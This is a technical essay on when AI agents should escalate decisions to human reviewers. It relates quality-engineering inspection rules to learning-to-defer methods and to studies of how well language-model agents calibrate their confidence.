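With a perfect reviewer, q is 1 and this rule reduces to the simple rule. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the refund threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and the takeover threshold from 0.998 to 0.948.

This reverses one of the earlier results. When the agent was 95% sure of its action in a takeover case, sending the case to a perfect reviewer saved $96 on average. With a 95% reviewer, acting still has an expected loss of $100, but escalating costs $4 for the review plus $100 for the reviewer's own errors, so the agent should act. The threshold never rises above q, however large the loss from an error, because consulting a reviewer who is less likely to be right than the agent increases the expected loss.

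*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule, in which the agent should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. This version also covers experts whose errors cause smaller or larger losses than the agent's, and losses that vary with the size of the error.

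q varies from case to case. For example, an agent might be 70% sure of its decision on each of two refund requests. In one, the evidence is a badly blurred receipt that a person can't read much better than the agent can. In the other, the customer says an employee promised a refund by phone, and the reviewer can listen to the call.

| Case | p | q | Threshold | Expected loss if the agent acts | Expected loss if it escalates |
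|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipt | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 | $12.00 | $15.20 |
| Promise by phone | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 | $12.00 | $4.80 |

The agent is quite unsure about both cases, so a rule based only on its confidence has to treat them alike. But the agent should escalate the one about the phone call and decide the other itself. It should defer when the reviewer is sufficiently better than it is, and those are not always the cases where it is least certain.

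Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that experts often have information the model lacks, as the reviewer does here. The system must then learn to recognize when that information helps, without having access to it.

### Training a system to defer

An engineer can write down the loss that a deferring system should minimize. In units of one error, each case costs

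1 if the system acts and is wrong

c_r/c_e if it defers and the expert is right

1 + c_r/c_e if it defers and the expert is wrong

and nothing if the system acts and is right. The difficulty is in training. Neural networks learn by making small changes to their internal numbers in whichever direction reduces the loss. A small change usually leaves every decision as it was, so the loss doesn't move. Then one case flips from acting to deferring and the loss jumps. Almost everywhere the slope is zero, which gives the training procedure no direction to follow.

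Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag construct one by treating deferral as an extra class. A classifier with ten classes gets an eleventh output for "defer", and the network divides a total share of 1 among all eleven. During training, the loss for each case is

−log(share of the correct class)

and, if the expert got that case right, the loss also includes

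−log(share of "defer")

A larger share means a smaller loss, so training raises the share of the correct class on every example, but raises the share of "defer" only on examples where the expert is right. In use, the system picks the option with the largest share.

To see why this gives the right decision, take many similar cases in which "approve" is correct 70% of the time, "deny" is correct 30% of the time, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The average loss gives the three logarithms weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The shares that minimize it are in proportion to these weights:

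| Option | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.7 | 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 |
| Deny | 0.3 | 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 |
| Defer | 0.9 | 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 |

"Defer" has the largest share because 0.9 is greater than 0.7. This is the rule p < q when review adds no loss. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that can include a loss for review. It weights each option by how much smaller its loss is than the largest loss among the options.

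A poor surrogate can produce a system that never defers. This happened when Mozannar and Sontag applied their own implementation of the 2017 loss to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's loss on its training images fell toward zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring looked like a bad choice for every image.

Their loss did better than training a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then comparing the two confidences. With plenty of data, the gain on CIFAR-10 was small, about one percentage point. The simulated expert in that test knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the separate models. On hate speech detection in tweets, with a simulated expert biased toward one group's dialect, the difference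 was half a point.

### Recovering the reviewer's accuracy

The extra-class method can choose the right option and still give a bad estimate of q. At the ideal minimum, q equals s/(1 − s), where s is the "defer" share. In the example above, this is 0.474/0.526, or 0.9. But the method does not limit s to one half, and any larger s gives a probability greater than 1.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

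Their alternative replaces the shared total with separate yes-or-no questions. One output estimates the probability that the image is a cat, another that it is a truck, and so on, while the last estimates the probability that the expert will be right. Each output has its own scale from 0 to 1, so the last one estimates q directly. The expert's estimated and actual accuracy differed by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the extra-class method after capping its estimates at 1. The new method's accuracy was about the same or better.

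This matters more for escalation than the accuracy figures indicate. When review is free, the system only needs to determine whether p or q is larger. When review has a cost, the system needs the actual value of q so that it can subtract c_r/c_e from it. Good estimates of p and q also remain usable when costs change, because only the ratio in the rule has to change. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, notes that a later method corrects the extra-class estimates too, by changing how the network divides its shares.

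### What consistency guarantees

Papers in this field emphasize whether a surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it fully leads to the best possible deferral decisions. An inconsistent loss can lead to wrong decisions no matter how much data is used for training. Both the extra-class loss and the yes-or-no loss are consistent.

The guarantee assumes ideal conditions, though: the network can represent any function, the loss is averaged over the whole population of cases rather than a finite sample, and the costs in the loss are correct.

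An experiment by Mozannar and Sontag shows how much the assumption about the network can matter. They generated 200 artificial problems, each with two groups of cases, and used an expert who was good at one group. The classifier could only draw a straight boundary, so it couldn't do well on both groups and should have learned the one the expert was bad at. The consistent loss only matched the method of comparing separate confidences. A modified loss, which ignored the correct answer wherever the expert was already right, beat that method by 6.4 percentage points on average. The modified loss worked better for this overly simple model even though, as Verma and Nalisnick point out, this kind of reweighting destroys the consistency guarantee.

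More recently, researchers have sought guarantees that apply to limited models. One of these, realizable consistency, requires that if some model of the chosen type could get everything right with the expert's help, training finds a model that comes arbitrarily close. According to Mao, neither the extra-class loss nor the yes-or-no loss has this property. Researchers have since found losses that have both kinds of consistency, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the work to systems with several experts. Realizable consistency applies only when a perfect score is possible, which is rarely true of real tasks.

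Other results bound how much a system loses when training stops short of the minimum. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give this bound for a standard surrogate:

excess deferral loss ≤ 2√(C₀ × excess surrogate loss)

Here C₀ is the largest possible cost of a case. For refunds it is 1.1 errors, one for the mistake and 0.1 for the review. If training gets within 0.01 of the surrogate's minimum, the bound allows an excess of 0.21 errors per case, or about $8.40. Sending every refund to the 95% reviewer would cost $6 per case in total, so the bound alone can't guarantee that the trained system would cost less than that. The real excess may be far smaller, since the bound describes the worst case.

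*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound without the square root for a different surrogate. With two models and two classes, the excess deferral loss is at most twice the excess surrogate loss. The two surrogates have different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a bound without the square root approaches zero much faster as training nears the minimum surrogate loss.

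### Leaving the model fixed

The 2020 and 2022 methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which is impractical for most agents built on large language models. Retraining such a model is very expensive, and a company that rents one may not have access to its weights.

Post-hoc methods, also called two-stage methods, leave the model unchanged and train only a router, a smaller program that decides who handles each case. The company runs its agent on past cases, records which actions were right, and does the same for its reviewers. The router learns from these records to predict whether the agent or a reviewer will have the lower loss on a new case. Soen and colleagues note that the best rule for a fixed model has the same form as before, with p now the accuracy of the company's existing agent.

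Their own method compares two imaginary collections of cases, one weighted toward cases the model handles well and the other toward cases the expert handles well. The system defers when a case is much more typical of the expert's collection than of the model's. In one version, the weight falls exponentially with the expected loss, so the ratio of the two weights depends only on the difference between the two losses. A cutoff on that ratio reproduces Chow's rule. The company can change how often the agent defers by moving the cutoff, without retraining the router. In experiments, the method was competitive with existing ones and held up better when the researchers corrupted the data.

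A fixed model can't specialize in the cases its reviewers find hard. Liu and colleagues argue that training the parts separately wastes data, because each classifier learns from all cases although the router may send it only a few kinds of case. Their experiments suggest a compromise in which the language models stay fixed and small classifiers make the final prediction from a numerical summary of each model's answer. The researchers train these classifiers together with the router, which decides whether a larger model is worth its cost.

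Montreuil and colleagues add the choice of what information to give the expert. Information is worth buying when it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than it costs. If a transcript of the phone call raises the reviewer's accuracy on a refund from 0.90 to 0.98, it reduces the expected loss by 0.08 × $40, or $3.20, so the company should pay up to that much for it. The best reviewer can therefore be someone who does poorly without the transcript but very well with it.

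### What data the methods need

Chow's rule needs only an accurate p, while learning to defer normally needs both the correct answer and the expert's decision for each training case. Most companies have reviewer decisions mainly for the cases they escalated, which are unlikely to be typical. A router trained on those cases would have to extrapolate how well reviewers do on the rest.

Mozannar and Sontag tried to train a system using fewer expert decisions. They had 50,000 images with only correct labels, and another 5,000 with both correct labels and human decisions. They used the smaller set to train a model to predict when a person would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing decisions. The final system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for an average person working alone. However, it sent almost half of the images to the person, which it could do because the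 experiment didn't penalize deferring.

Standard training with several experts requires every expert's answer on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses at most one expert's answer per case. The algorithm picks an expert at random, then requests that expert's answer with a probability that is higher when the routers it has not yet ruled out disagree about the case. It gives more weight to answers it was less likely to request, which keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

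Across ten datasets, the method gave about the same accuracy with less than 40% of the usual queries. On the datasets with two experts, asking only one of them already halves the queries, and the algorithm's choices reduced them further, to between 35% and 40% of the usual number. The experts were simulated, each with perfect knowledge of one class. The method reduces the expert queries needed to train the router, but not the number of live reviews afterwards.

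The algorithm by Moothedath and colleagues needs no training data. It learns its two thresholds while the system runs, by giving less weight to pairs of thresholds that would have led to higher losses. The small model's errors show up only when a case goes to the larger model, so the algorithm also sends over a random fraction of the cases that look clear, in order to learn from them. Over time, the average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed pair of thresholds. The algorithm treats the larger model as always right, so it is a poor fit for systems that escalate to fallible reviewers.

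The methods also differ in how much work a change in costs creates.

| Method | Data | If the costs change |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | An accurate p | Recalculate the threshold |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Correct answers and expert decisions | Retrain the model |
| Verma and Nalisnick | Correct answers and expert decisions | Recalculate from p and q |
| Soen and colleagues | Correct answers, with the fixed model's and the expert's decisions | Move the cutoff |
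| DeSalvo and colleagues | Correct answers and some expert decisions | Retrain the router |
| Moothedath and colleagues | Live cases only | The algorithm adjusts as it runs |

### Costs as an input

None of these methods estimates the costs. Montreuil and colleagues assume known fees for experts and information, and Liu and colleagues assume a known cost for each model. In their main experiments, both Mozannar and Sontag, and Verma and Nalisnick, assign a loss of 1 to every error and add no loss for the review itself.

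Those settings are convenient for comparing algorithms, but a company that copied them would get the wrong router. The agent would hand over every case in which the reviewer was even slightly better, because reviews would count as free. Training would also weigh all errors equally, so it would treat a mishandled takeover as no worse than a wrong refund. The mathematics allows a different c_e and c_r for every case, so a company that knows its own losses can fix both problems by putting them into the training data.

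## Do the two approaches give the same threshold?

Quality engineering and learning to defer lead to the same threshold when they start from the same losses and the same information about a case. Both rest on one principle, which is to intervene when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of intervening:

expected loss if nobody intervenes − expected loss if somebody does > cost of intervening

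For a television, the intervention is an adjustment before the set ships, and for an agent it is a review. Montreuil and colleagues prove a general version for a system that chooses both an expert and the information to give that expert. The best policy is to choose the available combination with the lowest expected loss, given what the system knows about the case.

### Three rules side by side

The common principle is easy to miss because the formulas look so different.

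| Rule | What the decision-maker knows | Expected loss without intervention | Intervene when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taguchi | How far this part is from its target, y − m | k(y − m)² | the deviation is greater than Δ_c × √(A_f/A_c) |
| Deming | The average defect rate of the whole stream, d | d × k2 | d > k1/k2 |
| Chow | The probability that this answer is right, p | (1 − p) × c_e | p < 1 − c_r/c_e |

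A_f, k1 and c_r are costs of intervening, while A_c, k2 and c_e are losses from an uncorrected fault. Each threshold depends on the ratio between its cost and its loss, and each rule assumes that the intervention works perfectly.

Only Taguchi's rule has a square root. To see where it comes from, write the loss in terms of the customer's tolerance, so that k is A_c/Δ_c². The factory should adjust a part when

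((y − m)/Δ_c)² > A_f/A_c

The left-hand side is the square of the deviation, measured as a share of the customer's tolerance. The engineer wants a limit on the deviation itself and has to take the square root of both sides. Chow's rule starts from

1 − p > c_r/c_e

Here the expected loss is proportional to the probability of an error, so nothing is squared and the plain ratio remains.

In the television example, the cost ratio is 6/150, or 0.04. The factory adjusts a set that is more than 20% of the way from the target to the customer's limit. An agent with the same ratio should escalate when its chance of being wrong is more than 4%. The percentages differ, but the expected loss is $6 at both thresholds, because 0.2² × $150 = 0.04 × $150.

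### Deming's rule without the average

Chow's rule gives Deming's threshold, k1/k2, when the buyer can't tell one part from another. If the buyer knows only that a share d of the parts is defective, every part has the same probability of being good, 1 − d. Under Chow's rule, the buyer inspects a part when 1 − d < 1 − k1/k2, which simplifies to d > k1/k2. This condition is the same for every part, so the buyer inspects all of them or none.

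Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, writes that if each batch arrived with a label giving its defect rate, the buyer could apply the all-or-none rule to one batch at a time and reach the minimum cost. He adds that real batches don't come with labels. An agent's calibrated confidence would be such a label, but for a single case instead of a batch.

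The label can save a lot of money. Suppose a refund error costs $40, a review costs $4, and the agent is wrong in 5% of cases. This is below the break-even rate of 10%, so a company that knew only the average would review nothing and lose $2.00 per case. Now suppose the agent's confidence divides the cases into two groups. The agent is wrong 1% of the time in the first group, which contains 90% of cases, and 41% of the time in the second. The average is still 5%, but the company can now review only the second group. Averaged over all cases, reviews then cost $0.40 and the remaining errors cost $0.36, for a total of $0.76 per case.

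Labels also help when the mix of cases changes. If the doubtful group grows to 30% of all cases, the average error rate rises to 13%, and Deming's rule switches from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, at $4 per case. Chow's threshold stays at 0.90, so the company still reviews only the doubtful cases, at a total cost of $1.48 per case.

### When the size of the error matters

Deming's and Chow's rules treat an answer as right or wrong. But many agents choose a value, such as an order quantity or a delivery date, and a small error does less harm than a large one. For these decisions p is of little use, because the chance that an order is exactly right is close to zero and the simple rule would escalate nearly every order. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* that a predicted number, unlike a classifier's score, can't serve as a measure of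 confidence.

An invented example shows what can replace p. An agent orders custom-mixed paint for a factory. Each liter short costs $1 because the factory has to buy a small extra batch. Each leftover liter costs $9 because nobody else can use it. The agent's uncertainty about how much the factory needs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 liters and a standard deviation of σ liters. A review costs $4 and reveals the exact amount.

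Suppose the agent orders its central estimate. With a normal distribution, the average shortfall and the average excess are then both 0.399σ, counting zero for an order that misses in the other direction. The expected loss in dollars is

1 × 0.399σ + 9 × 0.399σ = 3.99σ

This is more than the $4 review when σ is above about 1.0, so the agent should escalate above that point.

However, the central estimate is a poor order when leftover paint is so expensive. Reducing the order a little is worthwhile as long as

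9 × (chance of ordering too much) > 1 × (chance of ordering too little)

The two sides are equal when the chance of ordering too much is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The best order is therefore the 10th percentile of the agent's distribution, which is 1.28σ below the central estimate. The average shortfall rises to 1.329σ, but the average excess drops to 0.0473σ, and the expected loss becomes

1 × 1.329σ + 9 × 0.0473σ = 1.755σ

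Now the agent should escalate only when σ is above about 2.3.

| σ (liters) | Loss at the central estimate | Loss at the 10th percentile | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.99 | $0.88 | $4.00 | Order the 10th percentile |
| 2 | $7.98 | $3.51 | $4.00 | Order the 10th percentile |
| 3 | $11.97 | $5.26 | $4.00 | Escalate |

When σ is 2, an agent that considered ordering only its central estimate would escalate, which costs the company $4. Ordering 97.4 liters without escalating would cost $3.51 on average, because the order would be too small nine times out of ten but the shortages cost little. Asymmetric loss therefore changes the best action as well as the threshold, and a company that adjusts only the threshold will escalate too many cases.

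A factory makes a similar shift when it aims below the target voltage because voltages that are too high do more harm than voltages that are too low. But the factory has to choose one aim for the whole production line, while an agent can choose the size of the shift for each order based on how uncertain it is about that order.

With a squared loss, the square root comes back. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, prove that a system with this loss should predict the mean and reject a case when the variance, σ², is greater than the cost of rejecting it. If each squared unit of error costs k, the system should reject when kσ² > c_r, or

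σ > √(c_r/k)

This threshold has the same form as Taguchi's tolerance, but it applies to the system's uncertainty instead of a part's measured deviation. Both contain a square root because both use a squared loss. In practice the variance is usually unknown, so Cheng and colleagues instead train the system to decide whether to reject each case.

Reviewers are uncertain about amounts too. Mao and colleagues set the cost of deferring at the expert's own loss plus a base cost. Suppose the person reviewing paint orders still has an uncertainty of 1 liter. If the reviewer also orders the 10th percentile, escalating costs about $5.75 in total and the agent's threshold rises to a σ of 3.3. If the reviewer orders the central estimate instead, escalating costs $7.99 and the threshold rises to 4.6. Reviewers should therefore be told what each kind of error costs.

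### What each approach adds

Quality engineers used graded losses decades before Cheng and colleagues made what they call the first attempt at cost-based rejection for predicted amounts. Machine-learning researchers now have graded losses too, so the fields no longer differ much in this respect.

Taguchi's insistence on counting losses to people outside the firm is more distinctive. Chow's rule allows a company to include those losses in c_e but doesn't require it. Suppose an agent wrongly locks a customer's account, which costs the company $10 in support and the customer $40 in lost time. If a review costs $4, the threshold for locking an account is 0.60 when the company counts only its own loss and 0.92 when it counts both.

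Quality engineers also advise improving the process before adding inspection. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming argues that a production worker's job should be to achieve statistical control, and so meet specifications without the high cost of inspection, rework and replacement. The same advice makes sense for agents. When σ is 3, the agent should escalate a paint order, which costs the company $4. If access to the factory's stock records cut σ to 1.5, the agent could place the order itself at an expected loss of $2.63. The company would save $1.37 per order and could compare that saving with the cost of providing the records.

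Maghsoodloo's course notes for Auburn University distinguish the tolerance that a designer or buyer sets from the "natural tolerance", the range that a process achieves. Similarly, an agent may rarely reach the confidence that the loss function requires. If the threshold for account takeovers is 0.998 but the agent is rarely more than 99% sure, almost every takeover goes to a person. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue for human review but raise the expected loss, while a more capable agent would reduce both.

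Learning to defer adds the ability to decide case by case and allows for an expert who can be wrong. Deming's formula leaves out the checker's mistakes, although he writes that a checker in a service company may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. In his department-store example, a $0.25 check prevents an average loss of $0.50 per transaction if the checker finds every error, so the store gains $0.25. If the checker finds half of the errors, the check saves only the $0.25 it costs. At two-thirds, it saves about $0.33, and the store gains about $0.08 per transaction.

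### Where the manufacturing analogy is weak

Pan's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* calls the mapping from factory inspection to fleets of agents "almost embarrassingly direct." The formulas do carry over, but getting reliable numbers to put into them is harder.

A technician can measure that a television's voltage is 6 volts too high, but an agent can only predict its own error. If it could measure how far an order was from the right amount, it would correct the order and nobody would need a threshold. Sometimes the right answer is unclear even afterward. For example, two experienced employees may disagree about whether a customer deserved a refund.

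Factory methods also depend on a stable process. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969), Deming notes that a company can calculate what a process is capable of only once it is in control. Pan accepts this and recommends judging the output of each workflow separately, because a defect rate describes one process and mixing several makes the statistics useless. But a single workflow can change too. Refund requests after the launch of a faulty product may be nothing like those of the month before.

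Deming has a name for quality that swings unpredictably to either side of the break-even point: a "state of chaos". He warns that skipping inspection is not a rule for people who don't know their defect rate. For this situation he recommends rules that Joyce Orsini developed in a 1982 dissertation:

- If a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, inspect everything.
- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.
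- Otherwise, test 200 items from each batch, and inspect the rest if any of them is defective.

Refunds, with a cost ratio of 10, and takeovers, with a ratio of 500, belong in the last group. A company could use these rules for a new agent until it had evidence about the agent's confidence. But the company would have to hold back every action in a batch until someone had checked the sample, and customers may not be willing to wait that long for refunds.

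Another difference is that people who want to deceive an agent can adapt to the inspection plan, which parts can't do. Suppose an agent approves refund claims that it is 97% sure about, and fraudsters learn what wording gets their claims into this group. Once one in five of these claims is fraudulent, the agent is correct only about 78% of the time, far below the 90% threshold. The expected loss is about $9 per claim, more than twice the cost of a review. The agent's scores look the same as before, so the company would find the problem only by reviewing some of the confident cases or waiting for losses to appear. This makes Deming's advice to keep checking some of the material that a buyer doesn't fully inspect even more important for agents.

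Finally, companies replace models much more often than factories replace a proven process. Baudin recommends inspecting every unit when the item is new or the buyer doesn't yet trust the supplier, until the situation improves. He also observes that in high-technology industries, a product is obsolete by the time its process is mature. To be 95% confident that a new model's error rate on refunds is below the 10% break-even point, a company needs 29 reviewed cases in a row without an error. For takeovers, where the break-even point is 0.2%, it needs about 1,500. At 20 takeovers a week, that would take 75 weeks, and by then the supplier will probably have released another model. For rare and expensive cases, the company has to test each new model on old cases with known answers, or keep reviewing all of them.

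## What happens when the agent's confidence is wrong?

An overconfident agent acts on cases it should have escalated, and an underconfident one escalates cases it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju analyze a constant error μ, where the agent reports confidence p + μ when its chance of being right is p. Applying the correct threshold τ to that reported confidence is equivalent to applying a threshold of τ − μ to accurate confidence, and the expected loss rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a related bound for agents that can escalate partway through a task.

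Overconfidence is a bigger worry than underconfidence wherever an error costs much more than a review. For the customer-service agent, a review costs $4, a refund error $40 and a takeover error $2,000. If the agent's confidence is 5 points too high, it acts on some refunds that have only an 85% chance of being right, at an expected loss of $6 instead of the $4 review. On takeovers, it can act at an expected loss of up to $104. If its confidence is 5 points too low, it wastes at most the $4 review on any case.

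### Teaching a model the rule

An agent that follows the rule has to weigh the losses and accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, which found such different escalation thresholds, also tested these two abilities separately. Their four main tasks came from large records of human decisions: hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments that people had labeled toxic or harmless, and film ratings. The prompt usually gave an accuracy figure for a simple statistical rule, so a model could choose well without estimating its own accuracy.

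To estimate how accurate each model took itself to be, the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and measured how often the model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the figure and when the prompt gives an accuracy of 85%, it is behaving as if it were 85% accurate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. Individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some of the escalation curves were erratic, but noise alone would push about as many estimates down as up.

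GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average: it estimated its accuracy at 80%, and its actual accuracy was 78%. But across types of case, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low (on loans) to 27 points too high (on toxic comments). A company that checked only the average would have missed both errors.

The researchers then tried to teach two models the rule. They told the models that a wrong answer carried four times the loss of escalating, which puts the threshold at 0.75, and counted how often each model made the choice with the lower loss.

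| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, overall. Its predictions improved, but it also escalated less. The model did better only when it was given the costs and could reason about them.

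Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. Each example converted the accuracy given in the prompt to an error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. At 90% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is below 1, so the model should act. The fine-tuned Qwen model made the right choice 100% of the time, except in a case where both options cost the same. It did just as well on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

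When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates the model's ability, because it includes cases where the exact guess doesn't matter. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 0.98, so any guess in that range leads to escalation, which is nearly always correct. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 0.75, so the guess matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

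Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same split with a different design. They offered models a series of contracts for coding tasks, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its decisions and roughly broke even. The models that learned improved mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and only a little by choosing better ones.

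A company can teach a model the arithmetic or leave it to a line of ordinary code, but supplying an accurate p is harder. The escalation experiments covered only predictions with two possible outcomes and known, fixed losses, and most of the models were small or are now old. The results therefore can't show how well a current agent judges an hour of its own work.

### Confidence in long tasks

More recent studies come closer to addressing that question. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model read the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy when agents answered questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues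 (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model pick open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Coding | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions, answers given at least 90% confidence | 98% | 82% |
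| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

The mathematical result partly reflects how the model chose the problems. Noisy estimates are sometimes too high, and choosing the problems with the highest estimates selects many of the overestimates. Escalation has the same effect, because an agent acts only when its confidence is high.

Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, Qwen succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

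Agents are not always overconfident, though. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Agents also seem to judge their own accuracy better on single questions than on long tasks. For question answering, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.069, not much worse than a human tester's 0.053. In the coding study, GPT-5.2-Codex had an error of 0.42.

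A large gap between stated confidence and actual success is fairly easy to remove. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual success, and the error for GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the corrected confidence still barely separated successes from failures. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.58, where a coin flip would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. Rescaling can't change the AUROC because it keeps the cases in the same order.

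Calibrated confidence has little value for escalation if it doesn't separate the tasks the agent is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. If every task gets a corrected confidence near 35%, the company is in the same position as Deming's parts buyer, who knows only the average defect rate and must inspect everything or nothing.

Some agents are better at sorting their correct answers from their wrong ones. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on research questions that required long web searches. The confidence the models stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal did better than 0.60, apparently because the agents often dropped one line of search for another. Short answers to research questions may be easier to judge than code changes that span several files, so a company should measure both calibration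 and sorting on its own tasks.

A better prompt or more training can help an agent separate its successes from its failures. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs raised the AUROC for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks this could be chance, and it did not help GPT-5.2-Codex. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched whether it completed simulated household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, but still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

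### Acceptance limits and guard bands

Engineers who measure parts have a similar problem, because no instrument is exact. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, explains how to allow for this error. A tolerance limit applies to a part's true value, which nobody can observe directly, so engineers compare the instrument's reading with a separate acceptance limit. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

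Suppose a television's voltage must not exceed 135 volts, and the voltmeter's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 volt. If the factory accepts readings up to 135 volts, a set that reads 134.9 volts passes despite a 46% chance of being over the limit. If the factory accepts readings only up to 133 volts, a set that reads exactly 133 has a 2.3% chance of being over 135. This 2-volt gap is a guard band of two standard deviations, the default in one international standard that the guide describes.

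A wider guard band lets through fewer bad parts but rejects more good ones. The consumer's risk is the probability that a randomly chosen part is bad and still passes, so called because the customer usually bears the cost. The producer's risk is the probability that the part is good but fails. In an example from OIML, a machine makes 90 good resistors in every 100. With a narrow guard band, inspection passes 83 of the good ones and one of the ten bad ones. This reduces the share of shipped resistors that are bad from 10% to about 1%, but the factory rejects seven good ones.

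The right width depends on what each mistake costs. By Elkan's rule for a decision with two kinds of error, the highest acceptable chance of a bad part is

P(bad) = loss from rejecting a good part/(sum of the two losses)

For the voltmeter, if the engineer knows little about a set's voltage before measuring it, the rule gives these bands:

| Loss from accepting a bad set, relative to rejecting a good one | Highest acceptable chance that the set is bad | Guard band |
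|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 9 | 10% | 1.3 volts |
| 43 | 2.3% | 2.0 volts |
| 99 | 1% | 2.3 volts |

A guard band, like an escalation threshold, therefore implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Anyone who uses the two-standard-deviation default is in effect assuming that passing a bad set is 43 times as harmful as failing a good one. When a false rejection is the worse mistake, the band belongs on the other side of the limit. In another of the guide's examples, police enforce a 100 km/h speed limit with a radar that has a 2% uncertainty. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

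*An Economic Model for the Value Attributable to High-Quality Calibrations* (King and Nayak, 2023) applies the same balance to a factory that tests whether its production process has broken down. A false alarm stops the line, and a miss lets defective goods out. At the conventional rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses, lowering the false alarm rate by one percentage point would raise the miss rate by about 2.7 points. Those rates therefore minimize cost only if false alarms have 2.7 times the weight of misses, where the weight is the cost of each mistake times how often there is an opportunity to make it. A factory whose process rarely breaks down can tolerate a higher miss rate, even if each miss is expensive.

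### Confidence as an instrument reading

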